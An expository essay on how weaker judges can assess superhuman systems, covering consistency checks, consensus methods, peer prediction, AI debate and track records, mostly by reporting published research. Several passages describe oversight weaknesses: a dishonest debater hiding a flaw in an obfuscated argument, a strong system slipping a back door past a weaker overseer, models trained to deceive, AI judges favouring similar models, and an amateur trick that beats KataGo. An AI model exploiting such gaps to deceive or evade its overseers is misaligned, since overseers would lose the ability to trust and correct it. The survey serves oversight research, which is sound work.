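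The only-an-equal argument fails despite this objection, because a judge can choose the test. A candidate that solves problems in the first four rows after every human has failed is superhuman at those problems. But an employer or a government usually can't choose its problems, and many of the most important ones are in the last three rows. Success at checkable tasks is also limited evidence of ability at the others, because a company can train a system on millions of problems that a computer marks automatically, but has no comparable supply of marked examples of good advice.

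A judge can sometimes move a task up the table by demanding more from the candidate. For example, the judge can ask for a program together with a formal proof that it is secure, rather than search the program for security holes. Microsoft originally developed Lean for checking software in this way. The judge still has to decide whether the formal definition of "secure" covers everything that could go wrong, and a candidate that knows more about security may notice a gap first.

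## Judging answers that nobody can check

Many important questions have no quick test and no formal proof. If a machine recommends one tax system over another, or forecasts the population of Lagos in 2060, nobody can check its answer today. A judge can still ask the machine related questions and see whether its answers are consistent, ask other machines whether they agree, or have another machine argue against the answer.

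### Answers that contradict each other

A teacher who doesn't know whether 2^89 − 1 is prime can ask a pupil on Monday whether it is, and on Friday whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. If the pupil says yes both times, one of the answers is wrong, although the teacher can't tell which.

With many such pairs, the teacher can work out an upper limit for the pupil's accuracy. Suppose the pupil answers 100 pairs and contradicts himself on 10. Each of those 10 pairs contains exactly one wrong answer, so at least 10 of the 200 answers are wrong and his accuracy is at most 95 per cent. The teacher can't set a useful lower limit, because the pupil may have answered both questions wrongly in all of the other 90 pairs, which would make his accuracy only 5 per cent.

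*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) made this into a general method. The judge looks for questions whose right answers must be related in a known way, then tests whether the candidate's answers are related that way. For example, a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50 per cent chance of winning the World Cup must give it at least a 50 per cent chance of getting through the group stage.

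They tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. It rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If there are no pawns and castling is impossible, turning the board round makes no difference to the game, so the rating should stay the same. In 200,000 such positions, Leela's ratings changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 per cent of cases, and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 per cent, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 per cent and recommended a rook move. After Black made that move, the estimate fell to zero.

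Leela is superhuman at chess despite these contradictions. A contradiction shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, and the number of contradictions sets an upper limit on a candidate's accuracy. But a candidate can be well short of perfect and still be far better than its judge.

Fluri and colleagues also tested forecasts by two language models that are long out of date. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

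| What must hold | Strong contradictions, GPT-3.5 | Strong contradictions, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Some quantities can only move one way, such as the 100-metre world record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

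The stronger model did better on every check, but only slightly better on the last. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it refused bail but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

### What consistency leaves open

A judge can sometimes prove, before the outcome is known, that a better forecast was available. Judges often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance that a mayor will be re-elected and a 60 per cent chance that she won't. Whether or not she wins, the squared errors will add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Forecasts of 50 per cent for both would give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.

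But a judge can't use consistency to choose between consistent forecasts. Forecasts of 90 per cent that the mayor will win and 10 per cent that she will lose also add up to 100. Their squared errors total 0.02 if she wins and 1.62 if she loses.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures contradictions by the profit a gambler could make from them. If a forecaster gives each of the two main parties a 60 per cent chance of winning an election and trades at those prices, a gambler can sell the forecaster a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The gambler collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

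They applied ten checks of this kind to a range of language models and compared the results with the models' Brier scores. Models that broke a rule about conditional probabilities more often tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. The check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1 was much less informative. Its correlation was 0.60 on the forecasting-website questions and −0.36 on the news questions, where models that broke the rule more often tended to be slightly more accurate.

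One reason may be that some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to every question always passes the check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, which requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. But someone could pass all ten checks by inventing one detailed future and giving everything in it a probability of 100 per cent.

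Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to obey a chosen rule. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on that rule, but not reliably on others, and their accuracy did not reliably improve. Training on real outcomes can also have mixed effects on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that after such training, a small model's contradictions about pairs of events fell by 75 per cent, while its contradictions about events and their opposites rose by 46 per cent.

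More recent models pass the simplest checks. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most did very well on two that compared the possible outcomes of a single event. Models do less well when each question is asked separately. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found many contradictions in forecasts by GPT-5.1, even though it could search the news.

Yuan and colleagues then compared three ways of repairing the forecasts. Two removed every contradiction: moving the numbers to the nearest consistent set, which improved the Brier score by 2.8 per cent, and having a language model not trained for the task reconcile them, which made it 4.0 per cent worse. The third used a model they had trained to reread the reasoning behind each forecast. It improved the score by 9.3 per cent but left between a tenth and a fifth of the inconsistency in place, so ranking the methods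 by consistency alone would have put the most accurate one last.

In chess, the checks still expose weak candidates. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked six language models to rate 500 pawnless positions before and after turning the board round. Each model's two ratings were within three pawns of each other for at most 10.6 per cent of the pairs, and the models often called the turned positions illegal.

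The same checks find much less in a strong chess program. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many contradictions in Stockfish. They found far fewer when they used realistic positions and let the program search further ahead, and they found that the method stopped working beyond a certain search depth. Stockfish can still be wrong in ways these checks are unlikely to catch. For example, it would probably give the same rating to a mirror image of the blocked position that it wrongly rated as winning for White.

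There is some evidence that more consistent language models may be less reliable. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property and then to say whether it had that property. For example, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" was correct, and then answer it. The more self-consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes in a set confirmed by doctors, even after the researchers controlled for the models' scores on medical exam questions.

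Ten models are a small sample, and within any one model, greater consistency about a medical topic didn't predict more mistakes on it. Some models may also approve almost anything they are shown, which would make them look consistent and miss mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig accept that their tests don't fully separate this tendency from real consistency.

### An index of expertise

Psychologists have tried to measure human expertise in a similar way. Weiss and Shanteau (2003), in *Empirical assessment of expertise*, argue that an expert must respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their index is

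discrimination / inconsistency.

Suppose two doctors each rate how ill three patients are, from 0 to 10, and unknowingly rate the same records again a month later. The first doctor's pairs of ratings are 2 and 2, 5 and 7, and 10 and 10. The second doctor's are 2 and 6, 4 and 8, and 8 and 8. Without knowing how ill the patients are, a statistician can measure each doctor's discrimination between patients by how much the patients' average ratings vary, and each doctor's inconsistency by how much the repeated ratings of the same patient vary. Dividing discrimination by inconsistency gives 32 / 0.67 = 48 for the first doctor and 8 / 5.33 = 1.5 for the second.

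A doctor can't get a high score by giving every patient a 5, because those ratings would be consistent but wouldn't discriminate between patients. Discrimination and consistency are both necessary for expertise, but they don't ensure that a judge is responding to the right thing. Someone who rated patients by their height would discriminate sharply between them and repeat the ratings almost exactly, without knowing any medicine. *Criteria for performance evaluation* claims that doing well on both at once requires accurate evaluation of the cases, which is therefore too strong.

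Results with pilots have been mixed. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather conditions. In the first study, the three groups' scores on the index did not differ significantly, and flying experience made no difference. A second study, with a modified procedure, did find a link with experience. A low score is a reason to doubt a candidate, but a candidate may score high merely by applying some rule very consistently.

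### Working out ability from agreement

If several people answer the same questions, a judge can learn how good each is by comparing their answers. The anthropologists Kimball Romney and Susan Weller and the psychologist William Batchelder showed how in *Culture as Consensus* (1986). Anthropologists wanted to know what a community believed and which members knew those beliefs best, but they had no answer key.

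The method, called cultural consensus theory, gives each person a competence, which is the probability of knowing an answer instead of guessing. Take true-or-false questions and two people, A and B. If both know an answer, they are certain to agree. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, and they agree half the time. So

share of matching answers = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a* × *b*) / 2,

where *a* and *b* are their competences. Doubling the share of matching answers and subtracting 1 removes the effect of chance and leaves *a* × *b*.

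With three people, the judge has three such products and three unknowns. Suppose they answer 200 questions:

| Pair | Matching answers | Agreement corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 172 | 0.72 |
| A and C | 163 | 0.63 |
| B and C | 156 | 0.56 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third cancels B and C and leaves *a*²:

0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81.

So A's competence is 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.63 by 0.9 gives 0.8 for B and 0.7 for C. A also gets half of the questions A guesses on right, so A's expected score is 95 per cent, compared with 90 for B and 85 for C. The judge has estimated all three scores without knowing any of the answers, and could be far less able than any of the three.

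The judge can also estimate which answers are correct. Suppose a statement is equally likely beforehand to be true or false. If A says it is true and the others say it is false, the odds that A is right are (0.95/0.05) × (0.10/0.90) × (0.15/0.85), or about 0.37 to 1, which is a probability of 27 per cent. The judge should therefore side with B and C, even though A is the most accurate of the three.

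The method depends on three assumptions: every question has one right answer that applies to everyone, each person is equally competent across the questions, and, most importantly, people's errors are independent, so that two people who agree more often than chance would predict do so because they both know the answer.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The assumption of independent errors is most likely to fail when a candidate surpasses everyone else. For example, three specialists might have learned their field from the same textbook, which is wrong on 20 of 100 true-or-false questions. They all give the textbook's answers. A fourth candidate has worked everything out from scratch and gets all 100 right.

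The specialists agree on all 100 questions, so their corrected agreement is 1. Each agrees with the candidate on 80, for a corrected agreement of 0.6. Under cultural consensus theory, the specialists' estimated competence is therefore 1 and the candidate's is 0.6, which correspond to scores of 100 and 80 per cent. In fact, the specialists scored 80 per cent and the candidate 100. The usual warning sign, a set of agreements that no single list of competences can explain, does not appear here because competences of 1, 1, 1 and 0.6 explain all the agreements perfectly.

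A second candidate who had independently reached the same answers would change this. The two candidates would agree on all 100 questions, giving a corrected agreement of 1, whereas competences of 0.6 each predict only 0.36. The judge would see that there were two schools of thought, but not which was right. Two copies of one faulty machine would also produce this pattern.

AI systems often learn from overlapping data, so they may well be in the position of the specialists with the shared textbook. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar their mistakes are. Two systems that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions and both wrong on 1 per cent if their errors are independent. A raw overlap of 82 per cent is therefore no sign of similarity. An earlier measure corrects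 for this with

(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap).

If the two systems are both right or both wrong on 91 per cent of questions, the result is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to stop counting two different wrong answers as agreement and to account for how confident each system is.

Researchers found that more capable language models made more similar mistakes. When nine models marked other models' answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that resembled themselves. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model. On a multiple-choice version of the test, marked with a key, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. The preference for similar models was weaker but still present after the researchers allowed for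 differences in accuracy.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may differ. But the finding makes it risky to treat a panel of AI judges as independent, because the other judges may add little to the first one's verdict.

Developers also use agreement to train models, for example by rewarding a model for the answer it gives most often across many attempts at the same question. In their survey of such methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn that rewards become more vulnerable to shared errors, and to models that learn to exploit them, as they depend less on independent evidence.

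### Truth serum and peer prediction

The economist Dražen Prelec found a way to give a well-informed minority more credit. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), he proposed asking people both what they think the answer is and how they expect others to answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted.

Suppose a judge asks a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is the state's biggest city, and 65 per cent say yes. They expect nearly everyone to agree, and predict on average that 90 per cent will say yes. The other 35 per cent know the right answer but also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 80 per cent will say yes. Across the whole crowd, the average prediction for "no" is therefore 13.5 per cent, but 35 per cent actually say it. "No" is 2.6 times as common as predicted,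 and "yes" is only 0.75 times as common, so the method picks "no", against the majority. Prelec's original score uses the logarithm of this kind of ratio and adds a reward for predicting other people's answers well.

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy tested the idea in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017), with questions about state capitals, general knowledge, art prices and whether skin lesions were cancerous. Choosing the surprisingly popular answer produced about 21 per cent fewer errors than a simple majority vote.

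This method can favour the candidate who disagreed with the textbook, but that does not show that the candidate is right. On one of the 20 disputed questions, the three specialists say yes and expect everyone to say yes, while the candidate says no and expects the specialists to disagree. A quarter of the answers are "no", but the average prediction for that share was about 6 per cent, so the method picks "no". A crank who knows that nobody agrees with him would get the same result. The method was designed for large groups whose members form their views from evidence in a similar way, not for a single dissenter.

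A related family of methods called peer prediction scores an answer by how well it helps to predict other people's answers. If two students have each read a novel, one student's account of the ending should make the other's easier to predict. A made-up ending will help less. The judge only has to estimate how well one account predicts the other, and does not need to have read the novel.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A small model estimated how much one large model's answer helped to predict another's. A language model used as an ordinary judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models it judged were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the gap in size grew, and still worked when the models under test were more than 100 times larger. The researchers also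 trained a model with 8 billion parameters to deceive, then restored most of its lost truthfulness using rewards from a model with 135 million.

These results are encouraging for catching deception, since a lie that one model invents is unlikely to help predict what the others will say. But peer prediction would reward a mistake that all the models share, since that would help predict their answers. A true answer that only one candidate has found would score low, because it wouldn't help predict what less able candidates will answer.

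### Debate

Agreement gives the judge no reason to prefer one side of a dispute. In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to get such reasons. Two AI systems take turns making short statements for different answers, and a human judge picks a winner. Because one side wins only if the other loses, each has an incentive to point out the other's mistakes. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

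Debate can reduce an enormous question to a small one. Suppose a candidate says that a company's million invoices add up to £40 million, and a rival says they don't. The judge has no time to add them up:

1. The rival asks for separate totals for the first and second halves of the invoices.
2. The candidate gives two figures, and the judge confirms that they add up to £40 million.
3. If the overall total is false, at least one of these figures must be false too. The rival names one, and the candidate has to split it in the same way.
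4. After about 20 rounds only one invoice is left, and the judge looks at it.

If the candidate told the truth about every total, the last invoice will match, and the rival loses. The judge has read only one invoice out of a million. The theory is close to that of interactive proofs, but uses a second candidate in place of random questions.

Irving and colleagues tried a simple version of debate with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were chosen at random, it recognised 59.4 per cent of the digits. When two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns to reveal pixels in support of different answers, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time.

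Debate needs a rival who can identify the false half each time an argument is split in two. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater might present an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, without either side knowing which. The rival may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say where the argument fails. A step that the judge picks at random has a 99% chance of being sound, so the judge may accept the argument even though the rival is right.

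Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial answer in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other gives a probability for each instead of having to name the false one. The paper proves that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that arguments are stable, meaning small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. A long mathematical proof may not meet this condition, because one wrong line can invalidate it.

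### Stronger debaters and weaker judges

The best-known tests with language models date from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote passages, and the judges could see whether each quotation was real. Model judges got 76 per cent of the answers right after a debate, compared with 48 per cent without help. Human judges got 88 per cent right after a debate and 60 per cent without help. The judges also became more accurate when the debaters were made more persuasive.

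The debaters in these experiments had an advantage because they had read the story. A judge with the text and enough time could have answered the questions unaided. But a superior candidate may see something in the text that the judge would miss even after reading it many times.

In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested whether debate helps weaker models judge the answers of stronger ones. It helped when the debaters had a text that the judges lacked. When debaters and judges had the same information, as in questions about mathematics or logic, the results were mixed, and judges sometimes did about as well by answering the question themselves. But debate consistently beat consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that may be right or wrong and nobody replies.

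Having an opponent also helped in training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about stories, and judges became more accurate. When they trained models to persuade a judge without an opponent, accuracy did not improve. This fits the earlier finding that training a model to please hurried human judges made its wrong answers more convincing.

Debate can also help human judges assess disputed facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had people, some of whom began with mistaken beliefs, judge claims about Covid-19. Debate made them about 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. The improvement was about 15 points for people with mainstream beliefs and about 5 for sceptics.

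In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a strong system that tries to get something past its overseer and a weaker overseer that tries to stop it, and gave both sides Elo ratings, as in chess. They estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, but only about 10 per cent of the time when the overseer had to find a back door hidden in a program. The rates fell further as the gap widened.

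These results are compatible with the finding that stronger debaters help the judge. If both debaters improve, the honest one also gets better at exposing mistakes. But if only the dishonest one improves, or if both become so much more able than the judge that the judge can't follow the decisive point, the extra ability may help the dishonest debater more. Much therefore depends on whether the judge can find a rival as able as the candidate. A second copy of the candidate is equally able, but it may miss the same mistakes, and then neither side will point them out.

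Debate also exposes the judge to skilled persuasion, and AI systems can already be more persuasive than champion human debaters. Quotations that the judge can verify may help, but they are harder to provide in a dispute about tax policy than in one about a short story.

### Judging what one cannot improve

If judging an answer only required reading two sides of an argument, the judge might not need to be able to write a better one. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how closely language models' ability to judge answers is related to their ability to write better ones in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*.

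Researchers took answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model insert errors of four kinds. One error removed the condition from a command for deleting inactive accounts, so that the command deleted every account. Two models, the small Qwen3-8B and the larger Gemini 3 Flash, then tried to improve the damaged answers, once with a note explaining the error and once without.

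The researchers next picked out the cases where the small model had repaired an answer with the note but not without it. Each case gave them one repaired answer and one that was still faulty, and they asked the larger model which was better. The larger model chose the repaired answer 87.7 per cent of the time on questions where it had fixed the error without a note, and 72.2 per cent of the time on questions where it had needed the note.

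The drop of 15.5 points gives the only-an-equal argument some support, because it suggests that judges do worse where they could not have produced the improvement. But tossing a coin would be right half the time, so the figure of 72.2 per cent is hard to reconcile with the argument's claim that a judge can recognise only what it could produce. The evidence fits a weaker claim, that the knowledge needed for judging overlaps with the knowledge needed for improving.

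There are three reasons for caution. First, a model that failed to repair an answer once might have succeeded on a second attempt. Second, errors that are hard to repair may also be hard for even the most able judge to notice. Third, an AI system that had been given the intended correction decided which repairs had worked. Its verdicts agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of the damaged answers, but the researchers had no human verdicts on the pairs because people found the long answers too hard to compare.

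A stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had much more trouble with pairs from Gemini 3 Flash, preferring the repaired answer only 54.6 per cent of the time. But when it compared the damaged answers with the originals, it preferred the original at least 96.6 per cent of the time. A damaged answer differed from its original by one small change, whereas the attempted improvements also differed in tone, layout and length. The researchers found that the judge was drawn to changes of style.

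A judge who can't produce a better answer may judge better by controlling how the alternatives are presented. The judge can ask the candidate to change one thing in a report at a time and keep the rest the same, rather than rewrite the whole report. A good debate similarly narrows the dispute to one small point, such as a single invoice. This helps only if the judge can recognise the right answer once the question is small enough, and some questions may remain too hard for the judge however finely the candidate divides them.

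## Recognition in advance and recognition after the fact

A judge who cannot assess an answer now may be able to check it later. For example, nobody today can check a forecast of the population of Lagos in 2060, but people in 2060 can compare it with a count. However, people usually want to know how able a candidate is before they act on its answers, and the results arrive afterwards.

### Three moments

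Suppose an engineer offers a city a bridge of a kind that nobody has built before. The city could ask about such an engineer's ability at three moments:

- before the candidate exists, when the city can only ask whether anyone this able will ever turn up;
- after the candidate exists but before anybody relies on its answers, when the city has the drawings and must decide whether to build;
- after the results are in, when lorries have been crossing the bridge for ten years.

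How long it takes to find out whether an answer is right depends on the task. A teacher can multiply a pupil's factors of 8,051 in a few seconds, while checking the Lagos forecast takes decades. If a city abolishes inheritance on somebody's advice, its citizens may never agree on whether the advice was good.

### The argument from hindsight

Some people think superintelligence can be recognised only after the fact. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, argued for a version of this in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* (2026). The singularity is a supposed point beyond which people can no longer predict or control the development of technology. Seth thinks people will be able to identify it only in hindsight, because from any point on an exponential curve, the curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind.

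The arithmetic supports his reason. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, a rise of 1,023. In the eleventh year it rises by another 1,024, about as much as in the previous ten years combined. The same pattern holds after twenty years or fifty. Every year looks like the turning point, so the feeling of living at one is not evidence that it is happening.

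But a historian looking back a century later would find no special point on the curve either. To date the singularity, historians would have to use something other than the curve's shape, such as the first time a machine outdid everybody at a stated task. An observer who had chosen the task beforehand could often notice this on the day it happened.

*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives a better argument for hindsight. It describes showing a sketch of an air conditioner to people in the eleventh century who want to cool a house. They might understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they would not recognise the sketch as a clever solution, because they lack the facts that explain why it works. Once somebody ran the machine, they would feel the cold air and know that it worked.

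The general argument is that until a result arrives, the judge can go only by how an answer looks, and that this shows very little when the answer is beyond the judge's understanding. The second claim is largely right, as Kasparov found with the rook move, but the first is false. Some answers can be checked almost at once, and even when the judge has to wait for a result, the results of the candidate's earlier answers may already be available.

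### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper seems to rule out recognition before the candidate exists. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked thinkers who claimed to have found laws that fix the course of history. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know only later.
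3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

The second step is persuasive because predicting a discovery in full means making it. If someone in 1900 had written out the general theory of relativity as a forecast of what physicists would believe in 1920, that person would have discovered the theory.

This concerns the content of discoveries, and doesn't stop anyone from predicting that an ability to make them will exist. A physicist in 1900 could have safely predicted that physicists would know more in 1920. Similarly, a chess teacher can predict that a gifted pupil will be beating her within two years, even though she doesn't know what moves will be played.

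People have made predictions of this kind about AI systems that forecast events. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that compares such systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a survey built on studies by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that the institute's trend line of October 2025 projected parity in November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). This was about four months earlier than projected, but well inside the interval. The institute could make the projection without knowing what the later systems would predict.

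Other forecasts of AI's abilities have done worse. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them, and by November a proof made with Claude's help had passed several proof checkers. A single miss like this could be chance, since a good forecaster's 5 per cent events happen one time in twenty, but Astral Codex Ten describes a run of misses in the same direction. One possible reason is that forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before, which works badly in a fast-moving field.

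Popper's argument does count against more ambitious forecasts, such as how a superhuman candidate would change medicine or war. Those effects depend on what the candidate discovers, so a judge who can foresee its arrival may still be unable to foresee them.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge once tried to write something like a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can give a character possessions the author lacks, but has to think of the character's ideas.

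Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* makes the general claim that, in any field too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent cannot predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. A spectator who always knew where Deep Blue would move could make those moves and play as well as Deep Blue.

A reader of the article objects that someone could work through Deep Blue's program with pencil and paper and predict every move. That is true if time doesn't matter. Deep Blue could examine around 200 million positions a second, so a person spending one second on each position would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Like the only-an-equal argument, the principle needs "able" to mean able within limited time and effort.

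The spectator can still predict that Deep Blue will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of being unsure what a more capable agent will do but confident of the result it will achieve. The article explains how both can be true by inventing a second player, RandomBlue. In every position the spectator assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using exactly those probabilities.

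Suppose a game has ten turning points. At each one, two moves look equally good to the spectator, but one keeps the win and the other loses it. The spectator gives each move a 50 per cent chance of being played, whoever is playing. Deep Blue finds the right move all ten times, while RandomBlue does so on average once in 1,024 games. The spectator's forecasts of the next move are identical for the two players, but the forecasts of who will win are nearly opposite, because the spectator knows that Deep Blue will choose the better move without knowing which move that is.

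When Deep Blue makes a move that its opponent thought unlikely, it has probably found something good, so the opponent should expect to do worse than before. The opponent should expect to win sooner if RandomBlue makes the same move. If Campbell's account of the bug is right, Deep Blue chose one move in 1997 the way RandomBlue would, and Kasparov reacted as though it were a normal Deep Blue move.

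### What the prediction needs

To predict the result of a game, a spectator has to know what the player is trying to achieve. A chess grandmaster playing her six-year-old son may want to win quickly, or to lose narrowly without him noticing that she lost on purpose. A spectator who knows how strong she is but not which of these she wants can predict that she will succeed, but not who will win.

A judge may still recognise skill without knowing the goal. Arbital gives the example of people finding a giant alien machine. They could work out that its superconducting cables carry power efficiently, and infer that very capable engineers had built it, without knowing what the power was for. They would recognise the engineers' ability but could not predict what the machine would do next.

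The spectator also has to be able to tell who won. Suppose two strangers play a board game without revealing the rules, then leave without announcing the result. A spectator who already knew which player was better could be confident that this player had won, but could never confirm it and would learn nothing for next time. Much moral advice is similar, in that we can't confirm afterwards whether it was right.

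Finally, the spectator needs earlier evidence of skill. If an unknown program plays a strange move in its first game, nothing on the board shows whether it is a Deep Blue or a RandomBlue. A weak program that searches in places humans neglect will surprise them too, so unpredictability alone doesn't settle the question. Vingean uncertainty therefore cannot be how a spectator first recognises a superior player. The spectator's confidence about tonight's game comes from earlier games. A judge can likewise use results on old tasks to predict performance on new ones, provided that the new tasks are similar enough.

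### From a track record to the next task

For tasks that are alike, there is a simple rule. Suppose a candidate fails each task with probability *p*. The chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Statisticians ask how large *p* can be before the chance of such a run falls to 5 per cent. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 gives a failure rate of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. After 30 successes in a row the bound is about 10 per cent, and after 300 it is about 1 per cent. One failure among the 300 would raise it to about 1.6 per cent.

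The bound falls so slowly that a city would need three million bridges without a collapse to show that an engineer's bridges fail less than once in a million. Long before that, the city would have to rely on some understanding of why the bridges stand up, or accept the larger risk.

The rule also assumes that the judge notices every failure, that the candidate stays the same, and that the next task comes from the same pool as the old ones. A company that updates its AI system has, strictly speaking, a new candidate whose count starts again at zero. 300 sound bridges over quiet rivers are weak evidence that the engineer can build a safe one in an earthquake zone. If 5 per cent of her future work is of a kind she has never been tested on, she might fail at all of it. Her overall failure rate could then be almost 6 per cent, despite the 1 per cent bound on familiar work.

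This matters especially when the candidate surpasses the judge. A track record can include only tasks where the judge could tell whether the candidate succeeded, but the judge most wants help with tasks where that is hard to tell. These are almost by definition different kinds of task, so the 3/*n* rule does not extend from the first to the second. The number of past successes is therefore no reason to think that the ability carries over, though the judge may have other good reasons to think so.

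### Go programs that lose to amateur tricks

The Go program KataGo shows how badly a record of wins can mislead. It lost nearly every game to amateur-level programs that Wang, Gleave and colleagues had trained to exploit it. If it had won 3,000 games in a row against professionals, the rule would have put its failure rate at no more than one in a thousand.

In the most effective trick, the attacker lets KataGo surround a group of stones, then slowly surrounds KataGo's own ring of stones from outside. KataGo seems not to detect the danger until it is too late to save the ring, though a human player of moderate strength would notice it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and in 2023 won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

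KataGo's developers then trained it on positions from such games. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeatedly training the program against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three versions, mostly with variations on the same encircling trick.

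KataGo is still superhuman against opponents who play Go in the ordinary way, and the professionals' defeats were good evidence of that. But the 3/*n* rule assumes that tasks turn up without regard to the candidate's weaknesses, and this assumption fails when an opponent searches for a weakness and chooses positions that exploit it. A judge who expects hostile opponents can hire people to attack the candidate first. If they fail, that is some reassurance, but only about attackers with similar skill, time and ideas.

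### Forecasts that time will mark

Forecasting is a suitable test if the judge is prepared to wait. The judge needs no expertise in oil or elections to check a forecast, as long as the question is clear and has a set date. AI systems also can't have memorised the answers, because nobody knows them yet, as Metaculus (2026) points out in its announcement of a forecasting test for these systems.

Once the outcomes are known, the judge can mark the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. Suppose a candidate gives three events chances of 80, 30 and 90 per cent, and only the first and last happen. Its score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.05. Someone who answered 50 per cent each time would do worse, with a score of 0.25.

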